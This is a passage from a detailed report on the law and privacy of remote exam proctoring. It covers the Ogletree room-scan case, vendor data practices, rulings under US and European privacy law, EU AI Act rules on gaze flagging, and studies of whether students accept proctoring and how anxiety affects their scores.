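The amended opinion protected only Ogletree, barring Cleveland State from scanning her room unless it offered a reasonable alternative or had her express consent. Her lawyers wanted the order to cover all students, but Calabrese refused because nobody else had complained and other students might have consented. He also noted that the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many lawsuits for money, ruled out damages. According to The Cheat Sheet, Ogletree originally asked for $14,000 plus legal costs.

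The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private organisations. Above the Law's *Fourth Amendment Decision Isn't Going To Stop LSAT Or Law Schools From Scanning Your Room* (2022) noted that the ruling would therefore not affect the privately run LSAT or private law schools, although the same limit applies to public law schools and bar exams. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns in *Test Integrity in the Remote Learning Era* that students could still sue private schools under ordinary privacy law, and advises schools not to require scans.

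Cleveland State first appealed to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, in September 2022. It appealed again after the amended opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtual Exam Case Primes Privacy Fight on College Room Scans* (2023). Ogletree cross-appealed, presumably because the order protected only him. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Bloomberg Law that a decision upholding the ruling would probably influence judges elsewhere in the country.

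That decision never came. The appeal ended on December 4, 2023, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a website that tracks court filings. Benne writes in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the ruling was vacated (stripped of legal effect) for procedural reasons. Cleveland State is therefore no longer under the order, but it did not win a decision that room scans are lawful. News reports and university guidance from 2022 that call scans unconstitutional are out of date.

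No later court seems to have followed or rejected Calabrese's reasoning. Students have little incentive to bring another case when they can't get damages and may graduate before an appeal is over.

### Consent, consistency and the rest of the recording

Benne mainly criticizes the court for never considering, again for procedural reasons, whether Ogletree had consented. Ogletree had objected to the syllabus and mentioned the tax forms, but she scanned the room when the proctor asked. Benne thinks this may count as consent, and proposes that future courts consider the unequal power between teachers and students and require that students know they can refuse.

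Cleveland State would have struggled to meet that standard. The proctor testified that she would have let a student who refused take the exam and then told the professor, but she knew of no policy on refusals and had never had a student refuse. The university argued that a student who refused might get no credit. A student about to start a chemistry exam is unlikely to risk refusing without knowing the consequence.

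The Cheat Sheet draws nearly the opposite lesson from the case, arguing that Cleveland State lost because it did not require scans consistently. It quotes a lawyer who recommends a standard written policy and written consent at the start of each semester. Respondus' *Our Take on the Ogletree Ruling* (2023) also treats the case as narrow and unusual, and stresses that the judge did not ban scans.

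Clear rules would have removed several of the judge's objections, and earlier notice would let students put papers away and warn their families. But a consistent policy would mean scanning more bedrooms, and students who need the course and can't come to campus would still have no choice. Evidence that scans work would also still be missing.

Legal scholars have mostly been more sympathetic to Ogletree. Morehouse (2024), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University and the Future of Remote Learning*, regards mandatory remote-learning software as pressuring students to give up privacy, and advises other universities to learn from Cleveland State's mistakes. McDonald (2024), in *T.L.O. Goes Home*, focuses more on the legal test. *New Jersey v. T.L.O.*, the Supreme Court's main case on searches in schools, deals with officials who suspect a pupil of breaking a rule. A room scan requires no suspicion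 and takes place at home, so McDonald proposes a new framework based on Fourth Amendment cases from comparable settings. Calabrese had also found that *T.L.O.* did not fit, so he used the special-needs test.

The ruling also left open whether the rest of the exam recording is a search. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university's use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* raises this question about continuous monitoring. If scanning a bedroom for ten seconds is a search, it is hard to see why filming part of the same room for two hours would not be. A university would have a better argument that the recording is effective than that the scan is, because the recording covers the period when students actually cheat. But it also captures every relative who walks past.

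### What universities and vendors changed

Cleveland State exempted Ogletree from scans while the case continued, and it notified students and faculty of a modified policy. Calabrese declined to decide whether the modified policy was constitutional, because neither side had produced evidence of how it worked in practice.

Some universities went further than the ruling required. In *Room Scanning During Remote Testing Ruled Unconstitutional* (2022), the University of Vermont told staff they could not ask students to scan their rooms before a remote exam. The Ohio trial court had no authority over Vermont, but stopping the scans was a simple way to avoid a similar lawsuit. The University of Pittsburgh also bans camera sweeps.

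Respondus kept room scans, but students who use Respondus Monitor at home now agree to let the system record and analyse their "activity and surrounding workspace". The company also offers instructors sample syllabus text telling students to choose a place where they are comfortable being recorded. This advice is useful to students with several rooms to choose from, but not to someone like Ogletree, who had only one.

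Respondus Monitor shows the updated terms to the student, but not to flatmates, at the start of each session. The exam is then minutes away, which is even shorter notice than Ogletree had. The student's agreement may help the university in court, but the student has little chance to find another room or ask for an alternative.

Respondus also points out that Ogletree's side described the company's software as less intrusive than what the university did. But according to the amended opinion, the recorded instructions for both Respondus and Honorlock at Cleveland State included a room scan. With the software, a camera would still have filmed her bedroom, though not on a shared Zoom call.

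Honorlock more recently switched to a desk photo, which leaves out the bed, the wardrobe and probably most bystanders. It is unclear whether the Ogletree case influenced the switch.

### How much cheating do scans prevent?

No published study seems to have measured how much room scans deter cheating. The Cheat Sheet says it knows of no research on room scans specifically, but is sure that they are a deterrent. It compares critics to people who think locks are pointless because burglaries still happen. That comparison is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect safeguard is worthless, but it doesn't show how much a scan adds when a webcam is already recording the exam.

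The newsletter also argues that dropping scans would be unfair, because a supervisor at a test centre can always see the walls. A student at home could tape notes to her walls. However, a test centre belongs to the organisation that runs the exam, and its walls reveal nothing about the candidate's family or health.

*Rejecting Test Surveillance in Higher Education* (2022), a law review article, disagrees, calling the claim that proctoring services prevent cheating "ill-supported at best". *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* cites two studies, but both concern proctoring software as a whole. In one, a 2020 study from Radford University, people scored lower when software monitored them, which the paper attributes to deterrence. The other is evidently the Twente experiment, although the article wrongly describes all 30 participants as cheaters.

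A scan before the exam can reveal notes on the wall, a second monitor or another person in the room, but not notes that the student puts up afterwards or a virtual machine like those the Twente cheaters used. Students at Cleveland State could also switch off their cameras once the scan was over (Cassulo, 2023, *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*). Scans therefore probably work best against people who have not planned ahead. An unannounced scan halfway through the exam would be harder to evade, but it would interrupt honest students and give their families no warning.

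A university could measure the effect of room scans on cheating by randomly assigning students to exams with or without a scan and keeping everything else the same. Suppose 4 percent of students cheat without a scan and 3 percent cheat with one. Even if the university could identify every cheater, it would need about 5,300 students in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If scans halved cheating to 2 percent, about 1,100 in each group would be enough. Few courses are that large, but a vendor could combine exams from many universities.

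Universities could run a cheaper, rougher test using Honorlock's switch from video scans to desk photos, by comparing scores before and after the change on questions whose answers students could keep in notes around the room. If the video scans had been preventing much of this cheating, those scores should rise more than scores on other questions.

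## What happens to the recordings, and what does the law require?

After an exam, the room scan and the rest of the recording usually stay on a server that the vendor controls. Students seldom see the contracts that govern these recordings, but regulators can ask for them. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) gives a detailed public account of how McMaster University in Canada used Respondus Monitor.

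### From the webcam to the server

The software first captures the student's photo ID, then records sound and video until the exam ends. McMaster told the commissioner that the software also tracked facial expression, posture, speech and gaze direction. Respondus has no gaze flag, so the university may have meant the direction of the face.

Respondus also makes a face template to check that the same person stays in the chair. The company says it clears the template from the student's computer right after the exam and from the server's memory within two days. Before setting the priority score, Respondus compares the session with a baseline from all the videos it has analysed and with other students' sessions in the same exam.

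Proctoring browser extensions can access more than the webcam. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which these extensions requested permission to record the desktop, control tabs and read the computer's location. The researchers found that current extensions still request many of the same permissions, and sometimes more.

At McMaster, instructors received a spreadsheet of flags and could watch a recording only with the Academic Integrity Office's approval. Between 2020 and the commissioner's report in February 2024, the university reviewed recordings in two investigations, and both led to misconduct charges. This rule limits who sees a student's bedroom, but instructors have to decide whether to pursue a flag before seeing the video.

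The recordings last much longer than the face template. Bocconi University in Milan kept its data for 12 months, while Università degli Studi di Milano's *Informativa breve privacy esami a distanza* (2021) limits storage of proctored exam recordings to 30 days. ExamSoft's pandemic-era policy set no time limit. The company kept personal data while it had "an ongoing legitimate business need", according to Coda Story.

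If an institution records $r$ exams a month and deletes each recording after $T$ months, the number it holds at any time is

$$N = rT$$

A university that records 2,000 exams a month would have about 24,000 recordings stored at any time if it kept each one for 12 months, and about 2,000 if it kept each one for 30 days. The shorter limit reduces how many a thief could copy, but the university can't delete recordings immediately because a student accused of cheating may need one to defend herself.

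### Who may reuse them

Respondus' terms let the company take random samples of recordings to improve its product and share them with researchers under contract. The company removes names, courses and grades first, and McMaster described the data as anonymized. The commissioner disagreed, because a video of a student's face identifies the student even without a name.

She also found that students could not consent to this reuse or opt out of it. Respondus had written that it used no data from the European Union, California and some other regions for research or product improvement, so it could evidently run the service without reusing recordings.

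A ban on reuse has a drawback, because footage from real bedrooms is probably the best material for teaching a detector to find dark-skinned faces in bad light. Vendors could pay volunteers for such footage, or ask students for permission after the exam, when refusing can't affect whether they're allowed to sit it.

ExamSoft reserved a broader right to sell user data for marketing, according to Coda Story's account of a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group. The policy may have changed since. Police can also ask for recordings. Respondus says it checks and challenges such requests, but the commissioner found nothing in its terms requiring the company to tell the university about them.

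### Breaches

In 2020, hackers circulated a ProctorU database with about 444,000 user records. The database contained names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords, but no exam videos. That October, Verificient temporarily shut down its Proctortrack service after intruders got into its systems.

In 2021, researchers at the Dutch security firm Computest found a flaw in Proctorio's Chrome extension that would have let a malicious website read other pages open to the same user, such as an email account. Proctorio fixed the flaw, but it shows that the extension's permissions can create a risk even if the vendor never misuses them.

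No large leak of exam videos seems to have become public, though a company may not notice or announce every theft. Hutchinson and colleagues cite research finding that universities often lacked the expertise or oversight to buy this software safely and ended up with weak encryption and poor access controls.

### Can gaze data reveal a health condition?

Anyone who watches a recording may notice a tic, a drooping eyelid or nystagmus. No algorithm is necessary.

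Software might also detect conditions that a viewer would miss. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020) reviews research that links eye movements to many conditions, and to age, personality and drug use. Most of this research uses laboratory eye trackers.

Dyslexia is probably the most relevant condition, because people read during exams. In *Screening for Dyslexia Using Eye Tracking during Reading*, Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues (2016) used infrared equipment to record the eyes of 185 Swedish children as they read a short text. A program separated children with serious reading difficulties from the others with about 96 percent accuracy. However, the two groups were nearly equal in size, which makes the task easier than screening a whole class. If 5 percent of students had dyslexia, and a program correctly classified 95 percent of both those with it and those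 without it, half of the students it flagged would not be dyslexic.

Eye movements can reveal something about a person's health even when they aren't reading. In a study of only a few dozen people, Tseng, Cameron and colleagues (2013) recorded participants' eye movements as they watched short video clips for 15 minutes. The recordings distinguished people with Parkinson's disease from healthy older adults with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for always guessing the larger group.

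A webcam would do worse because it takes far fewer readings of each eye movement. A 10-degree eye jump lasts roughly 45 milliseconds, so a laboratory tracker that takes 1,000 readings a second gets about 45 readings of it, and a webcam gets one or two. Nobody seems to have diagnosed anything from ordinary exam recordings, and no proctoring vendor is known to try.

There is good evidence that gaze contains health information, but only weak evidence that anyone could extract it reliably from today's exam videos. A wrong inference could still harm someone, for example if an employer acted on it. Better software could also extract health information from old recordings in the future, which is another reason to delete them. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal something sensitive, so a company that inferred health information from gaze in Europe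 would face much stricter rules than one that only stored the video.

### Illinois and the bank exemption

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the strongest claims against proctoring companies have come from Illinois. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting this data, a private organisation must explain in writing what it will collect and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a deletion schedule, and delete the data once the data has served its purpose or three years after the organisation's last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

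People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show harm beyond the violation itself, so a student doesn't need to prove that anybody stole or misused her face template.

Face verification fits BIPA well because it measures face geometry to identify someone. Gaze estimation is a less clear case. A gaze tracker may measure dozens of points around the eyes. A student could call that a scan of face geometry, but the company could reply that the measurements can't identify anybody. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), about the numbers Facebook computed from faces in photos. An ordinary video recording alone isn't enough, because BIPA excludes photographs and courts look for a scan.

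Students sued both vendors and universities. In 2022, federal judges dismissed cases against Northwestern, Bradley and DePaul because BIPA exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on how banks and similar businesses protect customer data. Universities lend money to students and administer federal student aid, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated them as financial institutions.

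The exemption covers the whole institution, so a university's lending can protect it from claims about webcam monitoring during exams. This follows BIPA's wording but leaves a gap, because the federal law protects financial information and has no equivalent rule on face scans. Public universities don't need the exemption, since BIPA doesn't apply to state agencies.

Vendors had no such protection because they don't lend money to students. A federal judge let claims against Respondus proceed in March 2022, and the company later agreed to a $6.25 million settlement. The settlement did not determine whether Respondus Monitor had broken the law.

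The potential damages help explain why a company would settle. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation. Under that ruling, a student whose face was scanned 20 times in one exam could have claimed $20,000, even if the company was only negligent. Illinois amended the law in August 2024 to allow one recovery per person for repeated collection by the same method, so a similar claim would now be worth $1,000.

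### California and student records

In 2022, California passed Senate Bill 1172, a law specifically about proctoring. It allows companies that proctor exams in education to collect, use, keep and disclose only the personal information strictly necessary for the service. Unlike BIPA, it covers all personal information, including room scans and gaze data, and a student's consent doesn't allow a company to collect more. But the legislature removed a provision that would have let students sue, so enforcement depends on the state.

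"Strictly necessary" is also open to interpretation. A company could argue that it needs gaze data because it sells gaze monitoring, and no court seems to have settled whether that meets the standard. Respondus' statement that it didn't use Californian data for research dates from April 2022, before the bill became law, so the state's general consumer privacy law is a more likely reason for it.

The federal student records law, FERPA, applies to schools and universities that receive federal education money. A recording that a university or its vendor keeps about a student is normally an education record, and the student can ask to inspect it. The university has up to 45 days to respond, so the student may not see the recording before a misconduct hearing.

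FERPA usually requires consent before a university discloses student records, but the university can share them without consent with a vendor that qualifies as a school official. A vendor qualifies if it does work the university would otherwise do itself, under the university's direct control, and it may use the records only for that work. FERPA restricts what happens to recordings more than whether they are made. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students can't enforce FERPA in court. They can complain to the Department of Education, but its main sanction, withdrawing federal money, is too drastic for most cases.

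### Bocconi and the Italian rules

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 adds a condition for biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations must also collect no more data than they need and delete it when they no longer need it.

Bocconi used Respondus for written exams during the pandemic. In September 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the university €200,000. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Bocconi University*, the university had not properly told students that software would process their recordings, how long it would keep them, or that the data would go to the United States. The Garante also found that the 12-month retention period was longer than checking an exam required.

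Students had to consent before taking an online exam. Taking it in person meant a greater risk of infection, and they worried that refusing consent would hurt their grades. The Garante concluded that their consent wasn't voluntary. Transferring their data to the United States was also unlawful, because the contract relied on Privacy Shield, a transatlantic data agreement that the EU's highest court had already struck down. The EU approved a successor in 2023, so a university signing a contract now would have to check whether its vendor has joined.

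A Milan court later reduced the fine because it regarded the system as ordinary video for lecturers to review. Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in May 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The protection of personal data, the balance with the right to freedom*. Under the decision, as summarised in Foroeuropeo's *Riservatezza*, software processes biometric data when it analyses physical or behavioural features, highlights anomalies, and produces a video or photo that identifies the person or confirms who they are, even if a human checks the result afterwards.

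This is a broad reading. Where a student looks doesn't reveal who she is, so the argument that Article 9 doesn't apply would be stronger for a product that estimated gaze but never compared faces than for Respondus Monitor. The court put more weight on the combined result, a video of an identifiable student with her behaviour marked on it.

The Garante says the Milan court confirmed its decision in November 2025. *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a page by the proctoring vendor Constructor Tech, gives the final fine as €150,000. Both could be right if the court upheld the findings but lowered the fine.

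Italian universities can still record exams. Mulassano's *Testing and distance learning* describes an FAQ in which the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, accepts video of a student's face if the university extracts no biometric data. The Garante prefers tools that block other windows without logging what the student does. Software that processes body movements or keystrokes to profile behaviour needs a specific legal basis. This requirement would presumably rule out most gaze flags until Italy passes a law allowing them.

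Bocconi's current approach looks much closer to an ordinary exam. Bocconi University (2025) tells students that its legal basis for processing their data is its public-interest task rather than their consent, and that it does not use profiling or automated decisions. In exceptional cases, students can take an oral exam remotely in front of an instructor and a witness, but they still have to show their surroundings.

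### Consent when another university is available

The Garante went further in January 2026, when it fined the online university eCampus €50,000. The case concerned attendance at an online course for teachers, but the technology was much the same as in an exam identity check. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), students photographed their faces and ID documents before the course. The lecturer could start a check at any point during a class, and the software then compared a new webcam picture with the first one.

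eCampus had 400 to 500 people in an average class and said that a pop-up asking them to confirm their presence couldn't prove who was there. It argued that consent was free because anyone who objected could take the qualification at another institution, in person. The Garante rejected this, citing European guidance that consent isn't free merely because a competitor offers something equivalent. Otherwise, a student's freedom would depend on what other providers happened to offer.

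It also held that a public or private university carrying out a public task should generally not rely on consent, because students have too little power to refuse. eCampus needed a law that expressly provided for the biometric checks. The accreditation guidelines it cited required it to verify attendance but did not mention biometrics.

eCampus had originally kept the photos for up to 12 months. The Garante saw no reason for this, because a successful face match had served its purpose by the end of the course, and a member of staff could promptly look at any student whose face didn't match. eCampus also hadn't carried out the required impact assessment before it started the checks. It later produced an unsigned spreadsheet with no verifiable date.

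eCampus eventually went back to the pop-up, which weakens its claim that it had no alternative. The Garante gave it credit for cooperating and for having no previous violations. For a university with 49,856 students, the fine came to about €1 per student, so the cost of redesigning the system may have been a stronger deterrent.

### Amsterdam allowed it, Montreuil suspended it

Dutch courts were more willing to accept proctoring during the pandemic. In June 2020 an Amsterdam court refused to stop the University of Amsterdam from using Proctorio, in a case brought by student councils and a student. An appeal court upheld the decision a year later. (Robin Pocornie's discrimination case involved a different university, VU Amsterdam.) The courts accepted that the university didn't need students' consent because exams were part of its public task, and that it had no equally suitable way to hold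 some exams while campuses were closed.

That reasoning depended on the closures, so a university relying on it today would need another reason why students couldn't come to an exam hall.

In December 2022 an administrative court in Montreuil, near Paris, suspended the use of the exam software TestWe by the distance-learning institute of University Paris 8. The software was to monitor students throughout the exam and analyse video and sound for suspicious behaviour. Because this was an urgent procedure, the judge needed only a serious doubt about the plan's legality, and found one based on the GDPR's rule that personal data must be limited to what is necessary. The decision is therefore weaker than a final ruling against TestWe, but it came after the emergency that had helped the University of Amsterdam.

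### What McMaster could and could not do

Ontario's privacy law lets public institutions collect information without consent when the collection is necessary to the proper administration of a lawful activity. The commissioner found that supervising exams online was lawful during and after the pandemic, and that Respondus Monitor collected only what it needed for that purpose.

She criticized how McMaster informed students and contracted with the vendor. Students had to search several web pages to learn how the university would use their data. McMaster had a signed licence for LockDown Browser, which blocks other programs, but produced no separate agreement for Monitor, so the vendor's standard online terms applied to the far more sensitive recordings. She also found that reusing the recordings to improve the product was unlawful without students' consent.

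The commissioner recommended that McMaster get a written promise from Respondus to stop this reuse, and that it stop using Monitor if the company didn't provide one. She also asked for deletion at least once a year and a less formal way for students to challenge a flag before a misconduct case begins. McMaster was to report back within six months. These were recommendations, and most of the wider safeguards on AI went beyond what Ontario law required.

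The university had told her that it could use proctored online exams for efficiency and commercial viability "irrespective of necessity". She replied that the legal requirement of necessity still applied.

### Gaze flags under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI by its use, lists AI systems as high-risk if they monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. This covers automated gaze flags at a school or university, but not a recording that a person watches, because no AI detects anything. Hiring tests, such as those monitored by HackerRank, come under a separate entry for recruitment.

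A vendor may claim an exception for AI that only does preparatory work for a human decision. That claim would probably fail, because the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and software that assesses a particular student's behavior is probably profiling her.

Vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training and test data for bias, keep logs, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. Institutions must assign competent reviewers and tell students that the system is in use. The rules also cover vendors outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Products already on the market by that date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though the Act sets a separate, later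 deadline for systems for public authorities.

The accuracy duty could matter most to students. Vendors have published little about how often their gaze flags are wrong, but a university in the EU should eventually receive these figures with the product. A vendor could still test under favorable conditions, such as good lighting and few people who wear glasses.

The Act's ban on inferring emotions in education has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers singled out schools and workplaces because students and workers have little power there. The Act classifies emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk instead of banning it.

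Online exams may still use eye tracking to detect unauthorised material as long as it infers no emotions, according to EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish observing from inferring, so software may detect a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. By the same logic, proctoring software may record that a student looked off screen for six seconds, but not that the student appeared anxious. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion recognition in admission tests as a banned use, while detecting physical states such as fatigue falls outside the ban.

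The boundary could matter for Respondus Monitor, which records facial expressions, according to McMaster. Recording them alone doesn't break the rule, but using them to decide that a student is nervous would. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions, so a vendor would be unwise to advertise that its software detects an intention to cheat.

A proctoring system that complies with the AI Act still needs a legal basis under the GDPR. A gaze tracker could meet every requirement for high-risk systems and still be unlawful to use at an Italian university.

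### Four legal tests compared

| Case | Consent | Necessity and proportionality | Human oversight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bocconi | Not voluntary | Kept data too long | Did not stop the processing from being biometric | Fine |
| eCampus | Not voluntary, even with other providers available | Staff could have checked faces themselves | Available, but no substitute for a legal basis | Fine |
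| University of Amsterdam | Not required | No suitable alternative in the pandemic | Not the deciding issue | Allowed |
| Paris 8 | Not the deciding issue | Serious doubt that the monitoring was limited to what was necessary | Not the deciding issue | Suspended |
| McMaster | Required for the vendor's reuse | Software needed the data to work | Adequate, with an easier way to challenge flags recommended | Collection allowed, reuse not |

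BIPA relies on consent more than any of these decisions do, since a vendor that obtains a proper written release can usually go ahead. BIPA is therefore easy to comply with, but of limited use to a student who can't refuse. The Italian approach protects such a student better, but it can also prevent a university from offering face verification to someone who would gladly accept it to avoid a four-hour journey.

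Whether monitoring is necessary depends on the purpose it is meant to serve. Ontario's test is strict as written, since information that is "merely helpful" doesn't qualify and an institution must use another method if that would achieve its purpose. But the commissioner mainly asked whether Respondus Monitor needed the data to function. Nearly any program needs the data it was built to analyse, so the test restricts very little when applied this way. McMaster would have had a harder case to make if she had asked whether it needed Monitor to supervise exams once students could return to campus.

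Proportionality means that the benefit must justify the intrusion, so a university needs some evidence of a benefit. The evidence for gaze flags is thin because no published study has separated their effect on cheating from that of a plain recording. A university would therefore have more trouble defending gaze monitoring than defending a webcam and a human reviewer.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. YouTestMe's automatic negative conclusion could break this rule if a candidate lost a qualification because of it and nobody reviewed it. An instructor's approval may not be enough to comply. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's highest court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew heavily on it. The same could apply to a suspicion score if instructors almost always follow it, so a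 university that relies on human review should record how often its reviewers overrule the software.

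## Do test takers accept the monitoring, and can they refuse it?

Italy's data protection authority gave little weight to students' consent because they were in no position to refuse. Yet many test takers say they find proctoring acceptable, and more say so now than in 2020.

### Two surveys, four years apart

*Examining the Examiners* (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 102 American students in late 2020, during the pandemic. Hutchinson and colleagues asked 127 people largely the same questions in August and September 2024 and published the results in 2026.

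| | Balash and colleagues, 2020 | Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Had to use proctoring | 97% | 86% |
| Proctoring is a reasonable trade-off between privacy and integrity | 41% | 71% |
| It is a good solution for remote exams | 50% | 77% |
| It invades privacy too much | 52% | 34% |
| Concerned about sharing information with the company | 61% | 43% |
| Prefer a proctored online exam to a traditional one | 30% | 53% |

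The 71 percent figure comes from a chart in the newer paper. The paper's introduction gives 77 percent for the trade-off, probably by mistake, since 77 percent is the share who called proctoring a good solution.

People had also become significantly more comfortable with eye tracking, and with recordings from their webcam, screen and microphone. They seem to have got used to eye tracking, but they considered it no more necessary than the 2020 participants had.

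The two groups were very different. In 2020, 72 percent of participants were aged 18 to 24, compared with about 9 percent in 2024. Only about a fifth of the 2024 group were students. About a fifth of that group had last taken a proctored exam before 2020, so they had not experienced later changes to the software in their own exams.

Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant difference in privacy attitudes between students and other participants. This is only mildly reassuring, because a comparison of just 28 students with about 100 others can reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more, nearly as large as the rise from 41 to 71 percent. The two groups may also be comparing remote proctoring with different alternatives, since an adult taking a certification exam might otherwise drive to a test centre, while a student might use a hall on a campus she attends anyway.

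Both groups averaged about 6 out of 7 on a standard questionnaire about online privacy, so the newer participants weren't simply people who care less about privacy.

### Reviews and permissions

Reviews in Google's Chrome Web Store give a much worse impression. Hutchinson and colleagues collected about 3,500 reviews of 13 proctoring extensions, and the average rating was 1.5 stars out of 5. Of the 363 reviews they read closely, only six said the writer liked the software. (Proctorio had uploaded its extension again, which removed all its reviews from before 2024.)

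Unhappy people are more likely to write reviews, but that was also true in 2020, so ratings should have risen if the software had become much more pleasant to use. The share of reviews mentioning privacy did fall, from 55 to about 40 percent, though the two studies covered different sets of products.

The extensions requested much the same permissions as before. In 2020 Proctorio requested 22 permissions, more than any other extension Balash and colleagues examined. Honorlock's extension could activate on any page whose address matched certain patterns, such as "courses" followed by "quizzes", even if the student was not taking an exam. This matters more if the extension stays installed, and fewer than half of the people who had installed one said they removed it afterwards.

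### Convenience or resignation?

Hutchinson and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the change in attitudes. Remote exams are convenient, and people have resigned themselves to losing privacy.

Participants often mentioned convenience. One said the nearest exam centre was an hour away by bus or a $30 Uber ride. Of 29 people who had taken proctored exams both during and after the pandemic, 21 would not have preferred to take them in person. Just over half of all participants described their overall experience of being monitored as good.

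The evidence for resignation is more indirect. Some participants said there was no point in refusing because the companies already had so much of their information. Resignation would also explain why people stayed worried about privacy in general but objected less to proctoring. But the survey didn't measure resignation, and someone who values a short journey more than an hour of privacy could give the same answers.

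One way to separate the two explanations is to look at what people do when they have a choice. Someone who is merely resigned to the monitoring should take the alternative, while someone who values the convenience should still take the exam at home.

From 2023, LSAT candidates could choose between testing at home and at a test centre. That year, 61 percent chose the online version (Kilian, 2026, *No Room for Flexibility*). By August 2025 the share had fallen to 39 percent (ABA Journal, *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*). A large minority still chose a proctored exam at home when they had an alternative, which resignation can't easily explain. But the share fell over roughly the period in which the surveys suggest acceptance grew. Technical problems or changes in who could test remotely may have contributed to the fall.

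In Belgium, candidates for advanced training as general practitioners could also choose between a remote and an on-site exam during the pandemic, and 80 percent took it remotely. Andreou, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Remote versus on-site proctored exam*, report that the share was 94 percent at the University of Ghent but only 36 percent at the University of Antwerp. The exam and the software were the same, so local circumstances, such as travel or the advice candidates received, probably mattered more than their feelings about surveillance.

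Convenience therefore seems to be one reason test takers accept monitoring, at least among adults who live far from an exam centre. Some of the others may accept it out of resignation, especially those who had no choice.

### Anxiety and exam scores

People can accept the monitoring and still feel uneasy. In the Belgian study, some candidates found the software reassuring because somebody could help if the technology failed, while others found it distracting. One candidate, who was trying not to look up or to the side, wrote, "I had to constantly remind myself about my behaviour". If looking away helps people think, trying not to do it could lower their scores.

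Median scores were nevertheless almost identical, at 77.7 percent for remote candidates and 78.1 percent for those on campus. Candidates chose where to take the exam, so those who expected to struggle under webcam monitoring could avoid it. The software flagged 22 remote candidates as suspicious, all at least partly because of background noise, but reviewers found no fraud.

An average can also hide an effect on a minority. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, compared 44 psychology students whom ProctorU's staff watched by webcam with 587 who took the same final in a test centre. The two groups, which were not randomly assigned, averaged 155 and 156 out of 200. But among the online students, those with higher test anxiety averaged 145 and those with lower anxiety 162. Anxious students scored lower in the test centre too, so proctoring can't account for all of the 17-point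 gap. The link between anxiety and scores was stronger online ($r = -0.44$ compared with $-0.17$), although the difference between the two correlations fell just short of statistical significance.

In *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring*, Hall, Roberts and colleagues (2022) followed 384 pharmacy students whose college moved its exams to Zoom in the spring of 2020, with staff watching. Scores fell among first-year students and rose among second-year students, and the move affected students with high test anxiety no differently from the rest. Lectures moved online at the same time, and the second-year students also changed courses, so it is hard to tell how much proctoring affected scores.

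Proctored and unproctored exams are also hard to compare because scores may fall when cheating stops. *The fear of big brother* (Conijn, Kleingeld and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,760 Dutch students in 105 courses during the pandemic. Students reported more anxiety in proctored exams, but proctoring had no effect on their performance or on how tempted they were to cheat.

McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026), in *Watching you watching me*, did find that proctoring lowered scores. They proctored the first exam online in one section of each of three psychology courses and left the other sections unproctored. Among the 112 students, the effect appeared even when the exam was open-book, and anxiety statistically explained part of it. The open-book result is some evidence against the idea that scores were lower only because proctored students couldn't use their notes. But unproctored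 students could still have asked a friend for help, and students may have felt anxious because they were doing badly.

The best experiment on this question used human supervisors instead of webcams. In *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024) studied 567 economics students who took three midterms on their laptops. Each student took one midterm, chosen at random, in a supervised classroom. Scores were 7.8 percent lower under supervision. The drop was concentrated among students with high test anxiety, while students with little anxiety scored about the same either way.

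This result could mean that being watched harms anxious students' performance, or that they are more tempted to message a friend when nobody is there. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that moving an exam from a bedroom to a hall won't necessarily help anxious students. According to Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues, an earlier study found a larger drop in scores with a human supervisor than with a remote proctoring tool.

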